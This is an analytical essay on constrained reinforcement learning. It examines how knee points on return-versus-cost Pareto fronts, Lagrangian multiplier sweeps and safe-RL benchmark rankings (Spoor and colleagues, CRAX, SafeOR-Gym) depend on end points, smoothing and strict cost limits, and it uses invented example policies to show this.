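The agreement between the rules in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because four of its five policies could stay exactly where they are and still lose or gain the title of knee. Experimenters often train an agent that ignores cost, as Ray and colleagues did to normalise their scores. Suppose such an agent, G, has a cost of 400 and a return of 30. G has the highest return, so it belongs to the front and replaces E as the right-hand end. The range of costs is now 395 instead of 35, and the range of returns is 20 instead of 16:

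| Policy | Cost | Return | h without G | h with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 16 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| C | 20 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| D | 30 | 24.5 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| E | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0.71 |
| G | 400 | 30 | – | 0 |

The knee moves from C to E, whose cost of 40 exceeds the limit of 25. The earlier policies and the limit have not changed.

The knee moved from C to E because the slope of the line between the ends fell from 0.46 to 20/395, or about 0.05. At the new slope, the 20 extra units of cost that E incurs over C offset only 1 unit of return, and E earns 2 more than C. With G's return fixed at 30, the knee would have stayed at C if G's cost had been below 205. Which of the much safer policies counts as the knee therefore depends on how recklessly an unconstrained agent behaves. The smallest loss per unit gained does not reveal this dependence either, because E's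 ratio with G in the set is almost 2, higher than C's was without G.

Scaling the objectives to 0–1 divides each by its range, so a change of units does not affect a knee point defined by distance. A change of end points can still move the knee, because the ranges come from the two most extreme policies in the set.

Removing policies can also move the knee. If an experimenter first discards every policy above the limit of 25, only A, B and C remain on the front. C is now an end point and scores 0. B scores 0.10 and becomes the knee, even though C is still the feasible policy with the highest return.

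Other definitions have the same weakness. Heidari, Qing and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Knees in Bayesian Multi-Objective Optimization*, compare the distance rule with one based on hypervolume, the area that a policy dominates, measured from a reference point. Their default reference point has the worst value of each objective found on the front. In scaled units the area is then y(1 − x), and the knee is the policy with the largest area. Without G, the knee is C, with an area of 0.50, but adding G moves it to E, which has an area of 0.73 against 0.67 for C. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the reference point and that the extremes are hard to locate. Their algorithm spends every other step searching for the extremes before it can look for the knee.

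Angles also depend on the units. With G included and cost counted in unsafe steps per episode, the unscaled front turns by 36° at C and 8° at E. With cost expressed as a fraction of the 1,000 steps, it turns by 1° at C and 5° at E, so the sharpest bend moves from C to E. Li and colleagues note that angle methods assume objectives on a common scale, which real applications can hardly meet. Scaling to 0–1 would remove the dependence on units, but the angles would then depend on the end points. With G included, the scaled front turns more sharply at E than at C.

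Li and colleagues call computing knees for two objectives controversial, since people can look at the plot and decide for themselves. But the knee people see also depends on the range plotted. On a plot wide enough to include G, the policies from A to E all fall in the leftmost tenth, and the front seems to rise almost vertically and then turn near E. A knee found by formula or by eye means little unless the report also gives the two end points.

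### Knee regions, edge knees and fronts with several bends

A single knee point can be misleading when several neighbouring policies offer nearly the same trade-off. *Understanding knee points in bicriteria problems and their implications as preferred solution principles* (Deb and Gupta, 2011) therefore defines a knee region for problems where a set of solutions behaves like a knee. *Theory and Algorithms for Finding Knees* (Shukla, Braun and Schmeck, 2013) defines a "proper knee region" as the solutions whose trade-off measure stays below a user-specified threshold. With G in the set, C, D and E have h values between 0.66 and 0.71, so reporting all three seems more honest than singling out E.

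Deb and Gupta proposed a threshold for the bend angle to decide whether a bend is sharp enough to count as a knee. Giovannelli and colleagues object that a threshold set too high can leave a front without a knee and exclude practically important solutions. The right value depends on the problem, as the choice between S = 1 and S = 2 did for Kneedle.

Deb and Gupta also introduce edge knees, which behave like knees but lie near one end of the front. Suppose A did not exist, making B the left-hand end, and a user wanted at least 0.9 units of return for each extra unit of cost. Moving right from B gains at most 0.8 per unit, so this user would stay at B. The distance rule could never select B because it gives both ends a score of zero. Identifying B requires the user's exchange rate as well as the shape of the front.

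An end point can also be selected as the knee when the front dips below the straight line between its ends. Heidari and colleagues tested their methods on DTLZ2, a standard problem with such a front. The distance rule selected one of the ends, while the hypervolume rule selected a point close to the middle. A measured front can dip in this way even though the true front over all randomised policies cannot, and the choice between these rules then matters a great deal.

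Fronts with more than one bend occur in real problems as well as in test suites. Gupta and colleagues optimised the walk of a simulated humanoid robot, trading power consumption against its margin of balance. The front had one knee region for the phase when the robot stands on one leg and two for the phase when both feet are on the ground. Adding G to the invented front gives it a second knee if we compare each policy only with its immediate neighbours. C has a higher h than B and D, and E has a higher h than D and G. But the difference between C and D is only 0.0003, and Kneedle with S = 1 would discard C and keep E. If D's return were 0.01 units higher, C would no longer be a local knee.

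### Whether users prefer the knee

Deb and Gupta state that when a two-objective problem has a knee, the knee is "almost always a preferred trade-off solution". Branke and colleagues more cautiously describe solutions near knees as likely to be more relevant to the decision maker. Heidari and colleagues say that people will often choose the knee when they have no prior knowledge of the problem.

The utility rule offers a way to test the stronger claim. Suppose users weight scaled return and scaled cost linearly, and that every weight from 0 to 1 is equally common. C, as the knee of the original front, is then the best choice for 46 per cent of users. This is the largest share of any policy, but most users would still prefer something else. In general, the share is

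1/(1 + s_R) − 1/(1 + s_L),

where s_L and s_R are now the scaled slopes to the nearest supported points on either side. For C, these slopes are 1.75 and 0.22. A knee that suited 90 per cent of users, with the rest divided equally between the two sides, would need the slope to fall from 19 to 1/19. "Almost always" is therefore a fair description of a front with a nearly square corner, but an exaggeration for a bend like C's.

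The equal spread of weights is a strong assumption, and it depends on the end points because the weights apply to scaled values. A user who knows how much return they would give up to avoid a collision has one exchange rate, so the share of other users who would choose the knee doesn't matter to them. Some users also have nonlinear utilities, like the one who had to pay for a repair after any episode with a cost above 30 and preferred D. A cost limit departs even further from linear weights, because it makes cost irrelevant below the limit and decisive above it. Someone with a limit of 10 cannot use C, and someone with a limit of 40 would give up 2 units of return by choosing it. A stated limit is also the kind of prior knowledge that Heidari and colleagues assume is missing.

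Deb and Gupta support their claim with examples from regression, sorting, clustering and several engineering designs. People commonly use only one or a few of the many possible methods for such tasks, and Deb and Gupta argue that these are often knees of a problem with two conflicting goals. This makes it plausible that people value balanced solutions. It is weaker evidence about a new front, because a method can become standard for other reasons, such as being easy to compute, and because the analyst picks the two goals after the method is already standard.

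A more direct test is to have a program choose the knee repeatedly and measure the results. Moran and Morato (2025) did this in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis*, which estimates how likely a structure is to fail. Each simulation takes a lot of computation, so the program must select which design to simulate next. It can pick one where its predictions are most uncertain or one close to the predicted boundary of failure, and the best trade-offs between these two aims form a Pareto front. Fixed rules, including choosing the knee, generally worked well but did worse on some problems. Rules that changed the balance as the estimate improved met every error target within the simulation budget. The knee was a sensible default in that setting, but the best trade-off depended on how far the estimate had progressed,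 which cannot be determined from the shape of the front.

Deb and Gupta's condition, "if it exists", is important because most of the rules return a knee whether or not the front has a real bend. On a perfectly straight front, every policy has an h of zero. If the return of any one policy rose by a tenth of a unit, far less than the typical difference between two training runs, that policy would become the knee. The measured front for the Button task in Spoor and colleagues' experiments has a roughly constant slope, so a knee computed from it would also depend on small differences in return.

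Fronts with very few points are just as problematic. If a front has three policies and the middle one lies above the line between the others, the middle one is the distance knee, however slight the bend. *Balancing centralized learning and distributed self-organization* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports a front with only one point. A neural network nudged a simulated chemical reaction towards a stable pattern, and Ishikawa tried five strengths of control with four random seeds each. Only the strengths 0.030 and 0.045 produced a stable pattern in time. The stronger control used about 50 per cent more effort and gave a less selective pattern (0.277 against 0.296), so 0.030 dominated it. A follow-up with 11 strengths added two more that worked, and 0.030 dominated those as well. Ishikawa calls 0.030 the "practical knee", explaining that it uses the least effort of the feasible settings and is the only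 one that no other feasible setting dominates. Those are good reasons to choose it, but a front with one point has no bend, so none of the definitions above apply to it.

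## Experiments that trace a front by training many policies

Ishikawa's front had a single point because so few control strengths worked. Seeing the shape of a front requires many policies spread along it, and each usually takes at least one full training run. The most direct method is to sweep the Lagrange multiplier λ, training a policy at each fixed value and recording its return and cost. Spoor and colleagues obtained their Circle and Button fronts this way, in an experiment that has 2,480 training runs in the March 2026 version of their paper.

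### A sweep over 25 multipliers

The experiment covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a simple robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards has to avoid certain areas or objects. In the four velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), simulated walkers have to stay under a speed limit.

For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the one before. They used 10 random seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per run, which came to 2,000 runs for the eight fronts. They used another 480 runs to compare three ways of setting the multiplier, at two cost limits per task. The whole experiment took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core processor.

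The return and cost of each run are averages over the last 5 per cent of training, or 1.75 million steps. Each training epoch lasted 20,000 steps, so the average covers about 88 versions of the policy. If training has settled, these versions are nearly identical and the average describes any of them. If the policy is still alternating between cautious and reckless behaviour, the plotted point lies in between and may not describe any version that someone could deploy.

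### Slope as a measure of restrictiveness

Spoor and colleagues describe each front by its slope, the extra return available for one more unit of allowed cost. They call a limit restrictive where the front is steep, because tightening the limit slightly then loses a lot of return. On Circle, restrictiveness drops sharply at a cost of about 20, where the front flattens, while on Button it hardly changes. Hopper's front is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from 25 to about 300, and steep again after that.

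Circle has a knee near a cost of 20 and Hopper has one near 25, though Spoor and colleagues do not discuss knees. Near a cost of 300, the front bends the other way, and a small increase in cost beyond that point gains a lot of return, so the change of slope there is not a knee.

The flat middle of Hopper's front is a dent, and the front over all randomised policies cannot have one. The comparison runs, which were trained separately, show the same pattern. One method averaged a return of 1,683 at a cost of 24.5, another 1,713 at a cost of 347, and a third 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using a policy with the first result in one episode out of five and a policy with the third result in the other four would give an average return of about 1,920 at an average cost of about 348. That return is roughly 200 higher than the middle result, at almost the same cost. The third average varied widely between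 seeds, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Slopes are harder to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues find that the velocity fronts are generally steeper than the navigation fronts and attribute this to differences in the scale of return and cost. They still conclude that the velocity tasks have more restrictive constraints, but this does not follow. If the designers of Circle had multiplied every reward by 100, its front would be 100 times as steep, but the robot would face the same choices. In raw units, slope measures restrictiveness only within a task. It is also a poor measure of how hard a task is to learn, as Spoor and colleagues point out.

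### How smoothing moves a bend

The published fronts are smoothed averages over the ten seeds. Smoothing makes a noisy plot easier to read but also blunts a knee, because the average of several points on a concave curve lies below the curve.

The invented policies A to E show how large the effect can be. If we replace each group of three neighbours with its average, we get three points:

| Policies averaged | Cost | Return |
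|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11.7 | 16.7 |
| B, C, D | 20 | 21.5 |
| C, D, E | 30 | 24.8 |

At a cost of 20, the smoothed front has a return of 21.5, although C's actual return is 24. The slope at C fell from 0.8 to 0.05 before smoothing but falls only from 0.58 to 0.33 afterward, and the dent at D is gone.

Something similar may have happened on Circle. Spoor and colleagues used the smoothed curves to choose a multiplier of 0.8, expecting it to produce a cost of 25. Ten new runs trained with it averaged a cost of only 4.75 and a return of 45.2. Another method, which adjusted the multiplier to meet the limit of 25, averaged a cost of 23.4 and a return of 46.1. The additional 18.6 units of cost therefore added less than one unit of return. By these figures, the front is already nearly flat at a cost of 5, and its knee would be well below a cost of 20.

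Some of the plotted points are not on a front at all in the strict sense. If training found the best policy for every multiplier, raising λ could never increase the cost or the return. To see why, let π₁ be the best policy for λ₁ and π₂ the best for a larger multiplier λ₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other under its own multiplier:

J_R(π₁) − λ₁ J_C(π₁) ≥ J_R(π₂) − λ₁ J_C(π₂),

J_R(π₂) − λ₂ J_C(π₂) ≥ J_R(π₁) − λ₂ J_C(π₁).

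Adding the two lines and cancelling the returns gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(J_C(π₁) − J_C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₂ cannot have the higher cost. The first line then implies that π₂ cannot have the higher return either.

On Push and Hopper, however, the measured return rises with λ over small ranges while the cost falls. In these ranges, the policies with higher multipliers dominate those with lower ones. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing over seeds with very variable results may be responsible. An experimenter can at least remove the dominated points before drawing the front.

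### Why the multiplier is not the slope here

In theory, the best multiplier for a given limit is the slope of the front at that limit. The multipliers in this sweep cannot be read that way, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients. The gradient of the return, ∇J_R, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters increases the return fastest, and its length ‖∇J_R‖ is the rate of increase. Their update follows

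(1 − u) ∇J_R − u β ∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖.

Dividing by 1 − u leaves ∇J_R − λβ ∇J_C, so the weight on cost is λβ. At λ = 1, return and cost influence the policy equally. Experiments can therefore use the same range of multipliers for Circle, with returns in the tens, and Walker2d, with returns in the thousands. But β changes as the policy learns, so the weight on cost relative to return changes even when λ is fixed.

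On Walker2d, for example, a fixed multiplier of 1.19 gave an average return of 2,669 at a cost of 3.0. A method that adjusted the multiplier reached 3,128 at a cost of 22.6. Between these two results, return rises by about 23 for each unit of cost. Using 1.19 as the value of a unit of cost would therefore understate it by a factor of nearly 20.

The rescaling has a stranger consequence if the gradients are exact. Suppose a policy has reached a smooth part of the front with slope s. There ∇J_R equals s ∇J_C, so β is equal to s and the update is proportional to

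s(1 − λ) ∇J_C.

This update moves the policy towards higher cost and return if λ is below 1, moves it towards lower cost and return if λ is above 1, and leaves it in place if λ is exactly 1. An ideal sweep would therefore produce the two ends of the front and perhaps one arbitrary point between them. The actual sweep produced many intermediate policies, probably in part because noise in the estimated gradients keeps β from following the slope and because training ends after a fixed number of steps. A policy's final position may therefore depend on batch size and training time as well as on λ.

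The shape of the front also depends on the training algorithm. Spoor and colleagues repeated the Circle sweep with SAC, another standard algorithm, using 15 multipliers and five seeds. The resulting front had a different shape, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. They describe these results as preliminary, but changing the algorithm did change the slope at a given cost. How restrictive a limit is on the same task therefore depends partly on the training method.

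### Fixed and automatic multipliers at two limits

Most users of Lagrangian methods do not sweep λ. They set a cost limit and let the multiplier adjust during training. Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- **Fixed:** choose the multiplier from the smoothed curves and keep it constant.
- **Gradient:** adjust λ after each round with the update rule that Paternain and colleagues analysed.
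- **PID:** calculate λ from the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest rise in cost, each with its own weight. Engineers use the same kind of controller in thermostats and motors to reduce overshooting.

The experiments used a weight of zero for the third term of the PID controller and only one setting of the other two weights. The table lists the method with the highest average return among those whose average cost was within the limit. The brackets give average return, then average cost.

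| Task | Limits | Best at the lower limit | Best at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | fixed (43.4; 3.9) | PID (46.1; 23.4) |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | gradient (6.6; 9.1) | none |
| Button | 10 and 25 | gradient (0.5; 7.8) | PID (5.4; 24.9) |
| Push | 10 and 25 | gradient (0.6; 8.9) | PID (5.5; 20.4) |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | gradient (1,683; 24.5) | PID (1,713; 347) |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | gradient (3,128; 22.6) | gradient (3,400; 382) |
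| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | PID (2,965; 16.8) | fixed (4,089; 284) |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | PID (3,332; 18.6) | gradient (2,727; 323) |

The gradient update wins seven of the 16 comparisons, the PID update six and the fixed multiplier two. Walker2d is the only task on which the same method wins at both limits. On the navigation tasks, a benchmark would favour the PID update if it tested only at a limit of 25 and the gradient update if it tested only at 10.

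Some of these wins depend on the strict cut-off at the limit. On Goal with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier averaged a cost of 25.48 and the gradient update 25.52, so no method qualified. With a tolerance of one unit, the fixed multiplier would have won. Other violations are too large for a small tolerance to matter. On Goal with a limit of 10, the PID update had a return of 22.3, more than three times the winner's, but its average cost was 27.5.

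Spoor and colleagues call the fixed multiplier optimal and use it as the standard for the automatic methods, but its results show how hard it is to choose one from a smoothed curve. Its cost exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 comparisons and fell far below it in several others. On Ant with a limit of 25, it averaged a cost of 0.5 and a return of −2,602, while both automatic methods had returns above 3,300. For Hopper at 400, the chosen multiplier was 0.07, outside the range of the sweep. These runs are a poor estimate of the best achievable return at each limit, so the comparison is more useful for ranking the two automatic methods against each other than for measuring how far either one falls short of that return.

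### Choosing limits for a benchmark

Because the ranking depends on the limit, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at several limits, with at least one on a steep part of the front and one on a flatter part. They suggest 20 and 150 for Circle, 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, and 10 and 50 for Push. For Hopper, they suggest 5, 200 and 400, and for the other velocity tasks 5 and 400. Of these values, their own comparison used only 10 for Push and 400 for the velocity tasks.

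*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) supports using task-specific limits. Its experiments applied the same limit of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On Goal, three of the four methods had returns above 23. On Push, none had a return above 1.9, and on Button none exceeded 2.7, even though one method had access to the true cost function. The limit kept returns on Push and Button so close to zero that they barely distinguish the methods.

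The recommended limits also have weaknesses. The limit of 20 for Circle lies at the bend of the smoothed front, so a small error in locating the bend would put the limit on the flat part. Button's front is almost straight, so its two limits test different costs but are almost equally restrictive. A limit that separates algorithms well is also not necessarily a sensible safety requirement. A limit of 150 on Circle is useful for testing because the front is flat there, but it is unsuitable in practice because the robot could be far safer and lose little return.

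### Sweeping the limit instead

An experimenter can also vary the cost limit and let training find the multiplier for each limit. Huang and colleagues generalise this kind of training in Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), a framework that treats reward and cost as separate objectives. While the policy trains, the algorithm learns how strongly to favour each objective to meet the constraint. Lagrangian relaxation, the standard method of learning a multiplier, is a special case. Their algorithm for constraints that are not known exactly in advance learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraint, so a front made with it may have few points beyond the limit.

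A limit sweep gives the experimenter more control than a multiplier sweep over where the points fall. On the invented front, a multiplier sweep keeps returning to C, but limits of 10, 20, 30 and 40 target B, C, D and E directly. An exact solver would find all four, though a Lagrangian solver would have trouble with D because it is unsupported.

Training may not produce the requested point on the front. When Spoor and colleagues raised the cost limit on Hopper from 25 to 400, using the gradient update, the average cost rose from 24.5 to 358 but the return stayed at 1,683. On Ant, the return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 with the same change. The best achievable return cannot fall when the limit rises, since every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. The lower return on Ant must therefore reflect imperfect training or chance, and the result at a limit of 25 dominates the one at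 400.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a Lagrangian version of PPO with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35 on the hardest level of FormulaOne, a simulated driving task. Changing the limit made little difference. All three policies had a return of about 63.8 and a cost between 40.7 and 46.5, so each exceeded its limit. The paper concludes that this method offers no usable front over that range. This is a fair description of the three runs, but they all used the same seed and only one million steps, a thirty-fifth of the training that Spoor and colleagues used. The multiplier may not have had time to take effect. The runs do not establish whether the task has a front at lower costs.

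These cases also show why a front should use each policy's measured cost rather than the limit it was trained for. The three FormulaOne results form a small cluster above 40 when plotted against measured cost. If we plotted the returns against the three limits instead, we would see a flat line from 15 to 35 and might conclude that the agent could drive more safely without losing return.

### One policy for many trade-offs

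Training a separate policy for every point takes a lot of computation, so some researchers train a single policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the policy a cost limit and trains it to adapt to limits not used in training.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy of this kind from recorded episodes, without letting it act in the environment. At each step, the network receives the recent states and actions together with the return and cost still to come, and it learns to reproduce the recorded action. To use the trained policy, the user sets targets, such as a return of 80 and a cost of 10. After each step, a program subtracts the reward and cost just received, so the network always receives what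 remains of each target.

They then held the target return fixed and varied the target cost on five simulated robot tasks, with three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. The measured cost rose with the target and stayed below it. For targets beyond the highest cost in the data, both cost and return levelled off. This is reassuring for safety, since a simpler policy that imitated the data incurred far higher costs on one task when given such targets. However, the curve of return against target cost flattens where the data end, so a formula could place a knee there even if the task has none.

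The quality of the front depends heavily on the data. Liu and colleagues collected theirs by training a Lagrangian agent while gradually raising its cost limit, which is a kind of limit sweep. Tracing a front with the finished network takes little compute only because this earlier training had already covered the front. They also draw a front through the data by taking the highest return of any recorded episode within each cost limit. Each point on this front is a single episode rather than a policy's average, so a mediocre policy that happens to start in an easy position can produce a point with a high return and no cost. Liu and colleagues filter out such lucky outliers before training.

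Where the data are thin, the policy may miss its targets. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper bound on the gap between the return and cost requested and those achieved. It grows in proportion to

ε(1/α + 2)H²,

where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is a constant from their assumptions. The important quantity is α, a lower bound on the probability that the policies behind the data produce the requested combination of return and cost. If α falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the factor in brackets rises from 12 to 102. This is only a worst case, but it is worst for combinations of high return and low cost, which are rare in most data and which a user of the front wants most.

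Bai and colleagues add that ordinary training tries to match the cost target instead of treating it as an upper limit. Their version includes a Lagrangian penalty and gives more weight to episodes with good trade-offs. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on a standard collection of recorded data.

The constrained decision transformer also performed less well in a later comparison by other researchers, *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It stayed within the limit on one Circle task but incurred nearly three times the permitted cost on two Button tasks. Six of the seven methods listed exceeded the limit on the first Button task, so the task or its data may partly explain the result. The cost still needs to be measured, because it can differ from the target that a user enters.

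A conditioned policy can also make a front look more certain than it is. All the points come from one network and share its errors, so the curve is often smooth even if all of it is too low. Evaluating a network trained from one seed at 50 different targets still counts as only one training run.

### Combining weights and limits

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that conditioned policies scale to many objectives. The range of possible preferences grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and training a network for one preference can interfere with training it for another. Their method, C-MORL, trains separate policies in two stages. The first stage uses a few fixed weightings of the objectives, as in a multiplier sweep. The second selects policies from thinly covered parts of the front and trains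 them further, improving one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. This constrained training can fill gaps that the weightings left.

To find the thin parts, C-MORL uses the crowd distance. For each objective, it takes the difference between a policy's two neighbours, divides it by the range of that objective, and adds up the results. For B on the invented front, this is

(24 − 10)/16 + (20 − 5)/35 = 1.30,

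compared with 1.10 for C and 0.70 for D. C-MORL would therefore prefer B to C or D as a starting point. It might allow B a cost of up to 15, for example, and look for a policy between B and C.

The ranges again depend on the end points. If the set also includes G, the agent that ignores cost, B's crowd distance falls to 0.74 and E's is 1.21. The method would then favour E and could train its new policies in the wide gap between costs of 40 and 400. With a cost limit of 25, those policies would all be infeasible, and the gap between B and C would remain.

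## Benchmarks that compare algorithms on a front

A sweep shows what one training method achieves at many levels of cost. Benchmark papers more often train many algorithms at a single cost limit, plot one point for each, and pick out the points that no other point dominates. The result looks like the fronts in the earlier sections, but its slopes have a different meaning, and an algorithm's place on it is little evidence of whether the algorithm is safe.

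### One algorithm at many limits, or many algorithms at one

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each with three difficulty levels and a cost limit of 25. They used ten random seeds and 500 million steps per run. On the easiest level of Point Goal, where a small robot travels between goals and has to avoid hazards, the averages were:

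| Algorithm | Cost | Return | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | 10.2 | 27.1 | yes |
| CRPO | 24.8 | 33.2 | yes |
| PPOLag | 24.9 | 34.3 | yes |
| PPOPID | 24.9 | 34.0 | no |
| FOCOPS | 25.1 | 37.2 | yes |
| P3O | 25.2 | 33.6 | no |
| PPOSauté | 94.0 | 33.9 | no |
| PPO | 100.4 | 36.6 | no |

PPO does not use the cost signal, and PPOCost subtracts cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. The other six are designed to meet the cost limit. PPOLag and PPOPID adjust a multiplier, P3O raises a penalty while cost is above the limit, and CRPO switches between raising return and lowering cost. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy, and PPOSauté adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes.

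FOCOPS has 4 more units of return than CRPO and 0.3 more units of cost, a slope of about 13. This gap mostly reflects how well each algorithm learned the task. Both had the same cost limit, so the slope doesn't measure how much return either would gain from a looser limit, as it would if one algorithm had produced both points at two different limits. CRPO and PPOLag also lie well below the straight line from PPOCost to FOCOPS, and better training at a cost just under 25 would probably remove this dip.

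To study the trade-off, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it, as one would expect from a concave front.

The distinction matters a great deal for claims about algorithms. If two algorithms each have one point on the front, those points don't show whether the algorithms lie on the same curve or one is better at every limit. The distinction matters less to someone choosing which trained policy to deploy, since each policy is a candidate whichever algorithm produced it.

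### Feasibility first

Ray and colleagues' ranking for Safety Gym puts every algorithm that meets the limits above every one that does not, regardless of return, and only then compares algorithms by dominance.

CRAX uses a simpler version, in which the winner is the algorithm with the highest return among those with a cost below 25. P3O won 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, FOCOPS won 6 and CRPO won 3. PPOLag won only 2, although it stayed within the cost limit in 23, more often than any other algorithm.

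Because the cut-off is strict, some of these wins depend on small differences in cost. On the easiest level of Point Goal, PPOLag beat FOCOPS only because FOCOPS had a cost of 25.1, just over the limit. On the hardest level, FOCOPS had a higher return than P3O (63.6 against 56.0) but lost because its cost was 26.6. An algorithm that ignores safety can also win where the limit is too loose to matter. PPO won the easiest level of Humanoid Height, where a simulated humanoid has to crouch under a low ceiling, with a cost of 20.2.

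### The three steps of SafeOR-Gym

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, start from the front instead. Their benchmark consists of planning problems from operations research, such as scheduling power stations, running a supply chain and blending fuels. Return is usually profit or the negative of the money spent, while cost measures broken constraints, such as unmet demand or overfull storage. They compared eight algorithms in eight main test cases:

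1. Find the Pareto-efficient algorithms, meaning those on the front of average return and cost.
2. Score each of these by S_α = αR̃ − (1 − α)C̃, where R̃ and C̃ are return and cost scaled to run from 0 to 1. Repeat this for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Name the algorithm with the highest score for the most values of α as the best-performing one.

The paper defines an algorithm as Pareto-efficient if no other has both a higher return and a lower cost. Under this definition, all eight algorithms in the inventory problem would be Pareto-efficient, because every cost was zero and none could be lower than another. The paper lists only the one with the highest return, so it seems to have used ordinary dominance, which excludes an algorithm if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

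The limit of 25 plays no part in these three steps. Ramanujam and colleagues count separately how often each algorithm met it:

| Algorithm | Cases within the limit | Cases on the front | Cases as best-performing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| SACLag | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SACPID | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| P3O | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| OnCRPO | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DDPGLag | 1 | 1 | 0 |

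TRPOLag, a Lagrangian method that restricts the size of each policy update, was on the front seven times but exceeded the cost limit in three of those cases. SACPID, a version of SAC with a PID-controlled penalty, reached the front three times and exceeded the limit each time, with costs from 8,600 to 33,101. It met the limit only on the inventory problem, where every algorithm did. CPO, which solves a small constrained problem at each update, met the limit four times but reached the front only once. Counting places on the front would therefore rank SACPID above CPO, although someone who needed a safe policy would prefer CPO.

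At least one algorithm's place on the front is doubtful. In the energy-storage problem, SACLag has a higher published average return than TRPOLag (−68,690 versus −90,266) and a lower average cost (0.03 versus 0.05), yet the list of Pareto-efficient algorithms includes both.

In the fuel-blending problem and two chemical-production problems, no algorithm met the limit, so every point on the front was infeasible. In one of the production problems, TRPOLag was the only one of the eight algorithms on the front, but its cost of 71 was still over the limit.

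In deterministic operations research problems, unlike in robot simulations, an optimisation solver can compute the best possible return while enforcing every constraint. In the power-station problem, this return was −197,258. The two algorithms on the front were FOCOPS, with a return of −220,312 and a cost of zero, and TRPOLag, with a return of −218,334 and a cost of 9.19. The solver's schedule dominates both, and TRPOLag's return, the better of the two, is about 11 per cent worse than the solver's. In most benchmarks this gap is unknown, and the front of algorithms may lie well below the true one.

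### What the weighted score rewards

Dividing S_α by α and undoing the scaling turns it into a familiar expression. For α above zero, choosing the highest S_α is the same as choosing the highest J_R − λJ_C, with

λ = ((1 − α)/α) · (range of returns / range of costs).

The 101 values of α are therefore a sweep over multipliers, applied to finished policies instead of during training. Like any weighted sum, the score is never highest at an unsupported point.

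The air-separation problem shows what this means in practice. An agent schedules three compressors, which need maintenance from time to time, and can buy gas from outside to meet demand. In the version with random machine failures, five algorithms were on the front. The last two columns below count the values of α for which each has the highest score, first with returns and costs scaled over all eight algorithms, which reproduces the published winner, and then with DDPGLag left out:

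| Algorithm | Cost | Return | Wins, all eight entered | Wins, without DDPGLag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 7.9 | −1,240 | 7 | 5 |
| TRPOLag | 21.4 | −1,217 | 53 | 46 |
| P3O | 938.5 | −1,179 | 0 | 0 |
| SACPID | 8,600 | −524 | 0 | 0 |
| SACLag | 11,521 | −274 | 41 | 50 |

P3O and SACPID are unsupported, so neither is best for any value of α. SACPID comes close, since it lies only about 10 units of return below the line from TRPOLag to SACLag.

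DDPGLag had the worst return (−1,701) and the highest cost (11,676) of the eight algorithms, so it was not on the front. Without it, however, the best-performing algorithm would have been SACLag, which exceeded the limit by a factor of 460, instead of TRPOLag, which met it. DDPGLag sets the bottom of the return scale. Removing it shrinks the range of returns from 1,427 to 970 but hardly changes the range of costs, so the same difference in return has more weight. The end points of a front affected its knee in the same way, but here even a dominated algorithm can change the result.

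In the version without random failures, the rule does select an infeasible winner. SACLag and SACPID, which had identical results, tie for first with a cost of 11,461. By the same calculation, they win for 40 values of α, FOCOPS for 25 and TRPOLag for 36. TRPOLag, with a cost of 19.85, was the only algorithm within the limit, so Safety Gym's rule would have ranked it first. The winners' high return is also less impressive than it looks, because their schedules saved money while leaving much of the demand unmet.

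Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that scaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour algorithms with high returns. They still interpret a win over many values of α as robustness across preferences. This interpretation would require users to be spread evenly over α. A user's α also has no fixed meaning, because the multiplier it represents changes whenever the ranges change.

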